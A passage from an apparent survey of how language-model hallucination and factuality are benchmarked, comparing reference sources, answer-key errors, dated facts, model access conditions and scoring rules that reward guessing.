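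FActScore counts a claim as an error if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims and found 13 that a single Wikipedia sentence was enough to contradict. Finding the error in another seven required reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. For example, one biography credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to charity, but his page mentions none. Concluding from this that he made no donations seems much riskier than concluding that he wasn't in a film because his filmography doesn't list it.

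Irrelevant claims raise the same problem. The annotators labeled 14.8% of Perplexity AI's claims irrelevant to the biography and did not check them. The published percentages imply that these claims stayed in the denominator and lowered the system's score. Without them, the score would be about 85% instead of 71.5%. Both figures are correct, but a score of 71.5% does not mean that the annotators found 28.5% of the claims unsupported.

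### Live web search

A bigger reference can leave fewer gaps. LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts that call for long answers, came with a grading program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "the film" with its title. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the prompt, then writes search queries for the rest, five per claim by default, and judges whether the results support each claim. The verdict therefore depends on which results Google ranks highly and how the language model interprets them.

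Zhao and colleagues compared these references on the same 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access labeled each claim, and the majority label served as the truth.

| Method | Reference | Agreement with annotators | Minutes per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | 0.7 | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84% | 28.7 | $0.49 |
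| BAFE, by Zhao and colleagues | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search for claims it does not support | 89% | 7.2 | $0.07 |

The disagreements in the first row come partly from different definitions of truth. The annotators could use the whole web, so when FActScore rejects a true claim because it is missing from the person's page, the table counts a disagreement even though FActScore applied its own rule correctly. SAFE and BAFE use the annotators' broader definition, so their disagreements look more like real mistakes. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFE's mistakes to search snippets, which often lack context, and to repeated queries, which mostly return duplicates and noise.

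A live reference also changes without notice. *PASS-FC* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, notes that Google's results may change over time. Two teams could run SAFE on identical answers a year apart and get different scores, without knowing how much of the difference came from changes to the web. Saving the retrieved pages with each verdict would at least let others see what the claims were checked against.

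Several newer programs have improved on SAFE, mostly to save time. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, and VeriFastScore, which trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact collects whole documents instead of snippets and uses the checking model's confidence to avoid unnecessary searches. According to *PASS-FC*, FIRE can reach a verdict without any outside evidence. For claims settled that way, the reference is the checker's parametric knowledge instead of the web, and that knowledge may contain the same misconceptions as the model under test.

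### A curated answer key

A designer can write questions with known answers instead of looking up claims after the model has answered. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. One contractor wrote each question and answer with a link to a supporting page. A second contractor answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites. An LLM judge compares each model's reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

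Grading against a fixed answer key is fast and repeatable because no one has to recheck the facts. But any mistake in the key leads to a mistake in every model's score. To estimate how common these mistakes were, Wei and colleagues had a third contractor answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were correct, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the cited source. The remaining 28 were due to real faults in the benchmark, which gives an error rate of about 3%.

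Few of the faults were simple falsehoods. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had more than one right answer, including one about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Reputable sources also sometimes disagreed, as Wikipedia and history.com do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The 3% could also be an underestimate, because Wikipedia was a source for about four in five questions, and three people who rely on the same mistaken page will agree.

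Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) published a corrected version of SimpleQA, *SimpleQA Verified*. They reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions and reported how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step. The score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
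|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions with a shared source or similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Reconcile sources for non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Reconcile sources for numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Give numerical answers an accepted range | 1,073 | 58.4% |
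| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the removals were unrelated to errors. For instance, over a hundred of the original questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Only the two reconciliation steps dealt with wrong or disputed answers. Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with what several models with web search found. They removed 101 non-numerical questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected an unspecified number of other answers and links. For numerical questions, they used a language model to check whether the sources came within 5% of SimpleQA's answer, and removed another 44 questions that failed this test.

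Together, the two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The figures are compatible because Haas and colleagues had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and all three can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, acknowledges the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and still scored zero on, so the overall error rate is unknown. A random audit takes more work but gives a usable rate. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, researchers checked 481 reference answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from and found errors in eight, or 1.7%, again mostly because of ambiguous wording.

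SimpleQA Verified also introduced accepted ranges for numerical answers, because SimpleQA's judge had required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. When a model replied that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, the judge marked it wrong because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Of the 201 numerical answers the team classified, 89 still had to match exactly, 84 got a margin of about 1% and 12 a margin of about 5%. The other 16 were identifiers, codes or data errors. This step alone added 1.9 points to Gemini's score without changing any questions.

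The ranges let partly invented answers pass. One question is about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key now accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. A model that has learned only that the figure is roughly 2.1 million can invent the remaining digits and be marked correct. That is reasonable if the aim is to test rough knowledge, but many people would call the invented digits a hallucination.

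Gemini's final score is almost the same as its original score, because removing easy questions canceled most of the gain from a more accurate answer key. GPT-4o and two Claude models, however, scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new version, possibly because the team had used GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model to pick hard questions.

An error rate of 3% hardly matters when the best models score around 55%, but it matters a great deal as scores approach 100%. A model that answered every SimpleQA question correctly would score about 97%, unless the judge overruled the answer key. For a model that scores 95%, more than half of the apparent errors could therefore be due to the benchmark.

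### Literal truth against popular belief

SimpleQA avoids questions on which people hold mistaken beliefs for interesting reasons, but the older *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists almost entirely of such questions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on topics such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write this on the internet, so a model that imitates internet text well will produce it.

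Lin and colleagues needed a strict standard to mark such answers wrong, so they chose "the literal truth about the real world" for the benchmark. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so they report separately how informative the answers are.

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's reference answers themselves, with a supporting source for each question, so they decided which beliefs count as myths. They asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. A second outsider answered 250 questions with internet access, and they marked 6% of those answers false. They suspected that the outsiders had made some of these mistakes by rushing. Even if all of these were real disagreements, they would be much smaller than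 the gap between the second outsider, who scored 94% for truthfulness, and the best model, which scored 58%.

Models have since closed most of that gap, and the original TruthfulQA now has mainly historical value. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA's questions have leaked into training data and that some of its reference answers are incorrect. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) replaces the long list of options with one true and one false answer, matched for length and format where possible.

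The replacement didn't fully solve the problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only six surface features, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Again without the question, it picks the true answer in 68.9% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This happens because the reference is the literal truth, which is usually a denial when a question rests on a myth, and 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. On a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%, and models rank in much the same order as before. Neither revision was meant to correct false reference answers, and some answers that were true in 2021 no longer are.

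### Why a reference needs a date

*SelfAware*, a question-answering benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so the benchmark marks a model wrong for answering "India" and gives credit to a model with older knowledge for answering "China". Unless the question or the answer key has a date, nobody can say which model made an error.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tried to measure how often this happens. They selected the questions in five benchmarks whose answers can change, searched the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared them with the keys. Depending on the benchmark, 24% to 64% of the keys' answers to these questions no longer matched. The figure for TruthfulQA was 37%. Across eight models released in 2023 and 2024, 8% to 24% of answers to these questions were current but marked wrong because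 the key was out of date.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their sizes are less certain. The highest figure, 64%, is for BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, so an answer key unrelated to the present would still match about half the time. On another benchmark, Natural Questions, 24.19% of the answers had supposedly changed, and GPT-4o-mini lost points for giving the current answer on 24.06%. If these figures are right, a small model from July 2024 gave the July 2025 answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed. GPT-4o-mini also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, so some of this agreement may reflect the model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. In a manual check, about 90% of the retrieved answers matched the evidence.

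Supplied passages can go out of date as well. BoolQ pairs its questions with passages from 2019 or earlier. Without the passages, the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. When the model was given the passages, its answers agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts, so the passages made it more faithful to the supplied text but less factual.

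Benchmark designers can avoid the problem of changing facts by choosing questions with stable answers. Questions in SimpleQA had to have answers that stay the same over time and had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023. Questions about television series had to specify a season, for example. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of parametric knowledge in which Wikipedia must support each answer, and the answer must be static or tied to a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Such answer keys stay valid longer, but they can't show whether a model knows about recent events.

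The alternative is to keep the answer key up to date. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions divided equally among those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with false premises that the model should correct. Each question has a date for its next review. The team excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, committed to regular updates, and asked researchers to use the latest version. Questions can also move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

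FreshQA has two grading modes. The relaxed mode checks only the main answer, while the strict mode requires every claim in the reply to be accurate and current. A model that warns that its information may be outdated gets strict credit only if the fact clearly has not changed. In April 2023, the best accuracy was 46.4% in relaxed mode and 32.0% in strict mode. Those scores depend on which answers were correct that month. The correct answer to an identically worded question can differ in a later release, so anyone who reports a FreshQA score has to give the release and the date of the test.

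A dated key can also be used to check the dates in an answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) grades models twice, once on the answer alone and once on the answer and its time reference. Scores drop noticeably in some domains when the time reference is included. For example, a model might name Italy's president correctly but give the wrong year for the start of the term, and a grader whose key lists only the name would miss the error.

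### Questions without a single truth

Dates don't help when sources disagree about the same moment. Most designers leave such questions out. Vu and colleagues removed controversial questions from FreshQA, Wei and colleagues required a "single, indisputable answer", and Haas and colleagues dropped the cases they could not reconcile. This makes the answer keys more reliable, but the scores don't measure how models handle disputed research, where a confident one-sided answer may do more harm than a wrong date. In benchmarks for fact-checking programs, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected the clear labeling errors but kept the truly ambiguous examples in a separate collection, GrayFacts, where others can still study them.

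Some apparent disputes can be resolved by narrowing the question. Whether first cousins may marry depends on the jurisdiction, so TruthfulQA specifies California. If the question named no place, a model could describe one country's law correctly and still be wrong for a reader in another, and the answer key would probably reflect the law of its writers' own country.

Questions about fiction need a rule about which world they concern, as the Freedonia case did. TruthfulQA includes questions about how to defend yourself against a vampire "in real life" and what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. It marks answers from stories, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as false. SimpleQA takes the opposite approach. Its second most common source is fandom.com, a collection of fan encyclopedias. One of its questions is how many years a character in the series *Severance*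 worked in a certain department, and the answer key gives seven. Both rules are sensible, but a model that applied either one everywhere would get such questions wrong on one of the benchmarks.

When researchers disagree about an answer, a benchmark designer can use a bounded reference, meaning a specific version of a named source, and measure only whether answers are consistent with it. The question "What is the right dose?" then becomes "What dose does the 2025 edition of this guideline recommend?" Experts who reject the guideline can still agree on the label. Similarly, Bang and colleagues chose the model's input and training data as their reference because they consider an outside authority on truth hard to define and sometimes controversial.

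A score against a bounded reference is not evidence of truth, so a report that shortens "consistent with the 2025 guideline" to "accurate" misstates what the benchmark measured. A single source can also contain contradictions. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims, Min and colleagues found one for which Wikipedia was inconsistent. A table listed a single award for the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala's directing debut, while the text of the article credited the film with several. Designers who rely on a single encyclopedia therefore still need a rule for resolving such conflicts.

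## What is the model assumed to have seen or known?

Suppose a user asks when a small museum closes on Sundays, and a model answers 6 p.m. when the right answer is 5 p.m. If the opening hours were in the prompt, the model misread or ignored them. If they were only in its training data, it failed to recall them or learned an old version. If the museum opened last week and the model couldn't look up the hours, it invented the time, and the best available answer was "I don't know". The answer is false in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

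The formal definition records what the model could draw on as the view, V. Benchmark designers usually assume one of four kinds of access.

| Access | What the model can use | Likely sources of a false answer | When "I don't know" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | Parametric knowledge only | The model never learned the fact, learned it wrong or failed to recall it | When the model doesn't know |
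| Full document | The whole reference text | Misreading, or answering from memory instead | When the document lacks the answer |
| Retrieved subset | Passages that a search component chose | Missing or irrelevant passages, or misreading | When the passages lack the answer |
| Live search | Whatever the model's own queries return | Poor queries, poor results or misreading | When a reasonable search finds nothing |

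Google's FACTS suite tests several kinds of access separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes four tests: Parametric, a closed-book test of 2,104 short questions; Grounding, which supplies a document and an instruction to use nothing else; Search, a test of 1,884 questions in which every model gets the same search engine; and Multimodal, which uses questions about images. None of them covers the retrieved subset, where someone else's search determines what the model sees. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models tested in December 2025.

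| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did about equally well from memory, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high when given a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same average, yet Gemini was 7 points better from memory and GPT-5 was 14 points better with search. Someone choosing a model to summarize contracts needs the document scores in the first column, not the average.

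Claude's row shows accuracy 43 points higher on the search test than on the closed-book test, but search may not account for the whole difference, because the tests use different questions and the team filtered them differently. For the closed-book test, it kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search test, it removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

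The team also couldn't guarantee that the search questions required a search, because models differ in their training data and cutoff dates. Ideally, search could find each answer but no model would have seen it in training. The team settled for obscure subjects and questions with several steps, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. A model could still answer some of these from memory. The grader records only whether an answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the grades don't show whether a correct answer came from search, or whether a wrong one came from a bad query, bad results or a misreading of the results.

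The image test makes it hardest to tell whether an error comes from what the model saw or what it knew. In one example, a model given a photograph of a butterfly names the right family but the wrong genus. It may have missed a detail in the picture, or it may never have learned what that genus looks like.

### Training data as the yardstick

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's input (intrinsic hallucination) or its training data (extrinsic hallucination), and they treat factuality separately.

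Some false answers are therefore not hallucinations. If a model's training data end in 2022 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is wrong but consistent with what the model learned. Bang and colleagues similarly treat TruthfulQA as a test of factuality, because the false answers it detects repeat falsehoods that people write. They also don't count controversial statements as hallucinations if the statements have some support in the training data.

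The distinction is useful because hallucination and factuality can be improved in different ways. Teaching a model to decline when unsure can reduce hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it newer documents can improve factuality. But a large enough web crawl contains support for almost any popular falsehood, so the definition, taken literally, lets a developer lower the hallucination rate by training on more misinformation.

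HalluLens has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination. PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, with 500 pages from each of ten levels of difficulty. HalluLens estimates difficulty from how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, and a program checks each claim in the answer against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", a name that recombines words from real species names.

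The program generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them. Repeated runs gave similar scores, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point on PreciseWikiQA. In a sample, 2.8% of the generated reference answers were wrong. That figure may not include ambiguous questions, such as a published example about who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The answer could be President Truman, who dismissed him, or General Ridgway, who took over.

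Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024. The first three columns of results below are for PreciseWikiQA, and the last is for NonExistentRefusal.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all questions | Treated nonexistent things as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
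| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 86.4% |

Much of the variation comes from how willing each model is to answer. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but the newer version declined far less often. It got more questions right, but it was also wrong more often when it answered and accepted more of the invented names as real. Whether the newer version is better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. On LongWiki, where models rarely declined, GPT-4o did best, with Wikipedia supporting 71% of its claims. The checking program agreed with human annotators in only 76.8% of cases, so small differences on that task mean little.

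Despite the definition in HalluLens, nobody compared these answers with any model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the training data included Wikipedia, and they check answers against it. The FACTS closed-book test relies on the same assumption. This is reasonable, but if another page in the training data supported a "wrong" answer, HalluLens would count that answer as a hallucination even though it might not be one under its own definition.

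The assumption also affects how to read refusals. Bang and colleagues call them "false refusals" because the model should have seen the answer. But a model that has seen a fact once may still not know it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays immediately after its initial training. For such a fact, "I don't know" may be an honest answer. Models in the HalluLens study refused more often on questions from obscure pages.

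Questions about nonexistent things avoid this difficulty because there was nothing to learn. HALoGEN similarly prompts models about the "famous meeting" of people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 accepted almost none of these meetings, while Mistral 7B accepted 68%. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses nonexistent concepts as a stand-in for rare ones because facts about rare concepts are hard to verify in bulk. It reports that models behave similarly on both. If that holds generally, invented names can help show how a model treats real but obscure drugs or statutes.

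### Tracing errors to the training data

Ravichander and colleagues searched training data for the sources of HALoGEN errors and sorted the errors into three types. In a Type A error, the training data contained the correct fact. In a Type B error, the data contained the false claim or something that becomes false out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim. An error can be both Type A and Type B, for example if the data include accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites' claims that he was born in Kenya.

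The pattern varied by task. When models imported Python packages that don't exist, the invented names often appeared in web text, which makes those errors Type B. The researchers found 21 of Llama 3 70B's 29 invented names in one corpus, and 13 of GPT-4's 25 in another. Some were modules written for a single project, and others were deprecated packages or functions inside a real package. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the corpus, which makes the error Type A. For the impossible meetings, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating a story they had read.

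HALoGEN and HalluLens can disagree about Type B errors. HALoGEN counts a package as a hallucination if the official index doesn't list it. Under the HalluLens definition, one could argue that a model isn't hallucinating when it repeats a package name from its training data. But the argument is weak, because the original file used the name for a local module and never implied that other people could install it.

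Ravichander and colleagues also examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the more capable models, where the source was in the prompt. In 83% the model had garbled the source, and in 17% it had added something from outside. In the 2020 study of BBC summaries, outside additions were more common than garbled source material. The two studies used different articles and styles of summary, so better models may not fully explain the change. Retrieval would do little to prevent the first kind of error, because the model already had the right text.

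These labels show what was available to the model, not what caused the error. The model may not have learned the correct college even if it was in the corpus, and a false claim in the corpus may not have influenced the answer.

Outsiders usually can't do even this much. Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo came with public training data. For the Llama models and OpenAI's models, Ravichander and colleagues had to search two public web collections, C4 and OpenWebText, instead. A fact missing from these collections may still have been in the real training data. Searching for explicit statements also misses facts that a text only implies. For most commercial models, only the developer could apply the HalluLens definition directly.

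### A test that needs only the model's answers

Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the model ever gets the question right when someone rephrases it. Anyone who can query the model can run this test. They published it in October 2026, along with an audit of the field, a survey and a new evaluation of 14 existing methods.

The audit covers 91 papers on text models, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Kim and colleagues sorted the papers by how each defines hallucination.

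| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Only 23% of the 91 papers both used one of the top two definitions and treated hallucination as distinct from uncertainty. Another 11% used one of those definitions but treated signs of uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination. Just under half of the papers in these two groups (15% of all papers) concluded that models need outside knowledge, and about three-quarters of those had not checked whether the errors disappeared under different wording. The sorting is rough. For example, HalluLens is filed under "any factual error", although HalluLens insists that hallucination and factual error are different things.

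Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, before showing them the new categories. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between lacking knowledge and misapplying it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the vague definitions in the audit weren't a deliberate choice.

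The test starts with a question that the model fails to answer correctly. The researchers ask it again with different instructions, different decoding settings (which control how randomly the model chooses words), and paraphrases that add no hints. They then give the question one of three labels.

| Label | What the model does across all the tested conditions |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Answers correctly at least once |
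| Expressed uncertainty | Never answers correctly, and expresses doubt or declines at least once |
| Confabulation | Gives a confident wrong answer every time |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Here it only describes a model's behavior under the prompts tried. Kim and colleagues state that more prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach.

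About ten paraphrases seem to be enough for stable labels. Labels based on ten agreed with those from the full set of 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In one check of the decoding settings, Llama's wording was identical only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

Stable labels can still be misleading. A question is labeled a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly even once. For the typical question with that label, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%, and some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses. The full procedure uses 30 paraphrases, at least three instructions and five decoding settings, or at least 450 combinations. A model that guessed a birthday at random 450 times would have about a 70% chance of hitting the right date at least once, and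 the test would then count the date as accessible knowledge. With ten paraphrases and one setting, the chance would be about 3%. Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a model that always gives the true answer would appear to be confabulating.

Kim and colleagues' rule for uncertainty is a bigger problem. They define hallucination as a confident wrong answer, but a single expression of doubt under any condition removes a question from that category. They labeled the same kind of errors with and without an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

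| Labeling conditions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The second scheme reclassified most of the confabulations as expressed uncertainty, although the original prompt had not changed. A user who typed that prompt could have received a confident falsehood that the second scheme does not count as a hallucination. Conversely, if a model declines the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, under the formal rule this is a semantic illusion and therefore a hallucination. Labeling the original answer's confidence separately from the model's behavior on rephrasings would avoid both results.

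### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The closed-book questions came from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The methods were given only the original questions. The table gives averages for the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure uses labels made without the invitation to say "I don't know", and the second uses labels made with it.

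| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Errors the detector missed | 34.2% / 50.4% | 35.6% / 35.9% | 22.9% / 30.8% |
| Flagged errors the method corrected | 3.9% / 2.2% | 29.5% / 30.4% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

The difference in correction is large and fairly consistent. These methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but almost none of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, though they too did better on semantic illusions. The differences in detection are much less certain, because miss rates varied so widely between methods (standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points) that a few methods could easily account for the rise to 50.4%.

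The type of uncertainty signal also seemed to matter. Methods that look for doubt in the wording were best at catching expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the network's internal activations did best on confabulations. Methods that compare several answers for consistency corrected semantic illusions most often. Some of these groups contain only two methods, so the ranking is tentative.

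The correction result may be partly circular, since a semantic illusion is by definition an error that rephrasing can fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't use paraphrasing. But if a model sometimes gives the right answer, almost any disturbance might produce it, and the definition excludes such questions from confabulation. The result for outside knowledge is more informative, because a document containing the answer should help most when the model can't produce it alone. Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods often failed to supply the missing fact.

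They also count it as a failure when a detector gives its highest scores to expressed uncertainty, because they don't consider that hallucination. This is fair for a plain "I don't know". But for many questions with that label, the model may have given a confident wrong answer to the original prompt, and a user would want a warning about those.

Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. Researchers should report the three categories separately and try rephrasing a question before concluding that the model needs new documents. Testing ten paraphrases takes little work compared with building a retrieval system.

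### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Whether a model is right to abstain depends on what information it has. In the FACTS document test, the answer is in the prompt, so an evasive reply counts as a failure. If a user asks why revenue fell and the model replies that the company "faced challenges", the graders disqualify the reply even though the document supports it. When a question is about an invented animal, declining to answer is the only right response. Abstentions are hardest to judge on closed-book questions, where the model may or may not know the answer.

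Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks handle these cases badly and so help hallucination persist. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing scores p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

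They propose a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence threshold t that the prompt states. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the expected score for answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which equals (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a mistake) and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering at the 50% threshold and lose 0.6 at the 75% threshold.

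The FACTS closed-book results show how much the scoring rule can matter. Wrong answers below are the total minus correct and declined answers, and the last column deducts 1 point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 57.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 55.7 | 24.7 |
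| o4 mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% | 20.4 | −48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 16.0 | −0.4 |

On plain accuracy, the suite's main measure, o4 mini beats GPT-5 mini, although it gave about four times as many wrong answers. The penalty reverses the order of both pairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models might have behaved differently if their instructions had mentioned a penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions. Without it, the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be.

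Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't help much while the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". It is less clear how much this affects models, since the paper doesn't train a model with and without credit for "I don't know" and compare the results.

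Liu and colleagues agree that calibration helps but argue that it doesn't solve the whole problem. They imagine a web agent whose internal picture of a page omits a "Submit" button that is there. A well-calibrated agent may say that it is unsure how to proceed. It makes no false statement, but the form remains unsubmitted because the agent's picture of the page is still wrong.

The two positions disagree less than they appear to. Kalai and colleagues never claim that abstaining supplies missing knowledge, and under their scoring rule the uncertain agent would earn nothing, while one that found the button would earn a point. But the reply exposes a weakness in any benchmark that reports only false statements, because such a benchmark can't distinguish a model that has learned more from one that has learned to abstain. In Kim and colleagues' labels, for example, inviting the models to say "I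 don't know" moved about a third of the errors out of confabulation, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by only two percentage points.

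## Which source should win when sources conflict, and do models comply?

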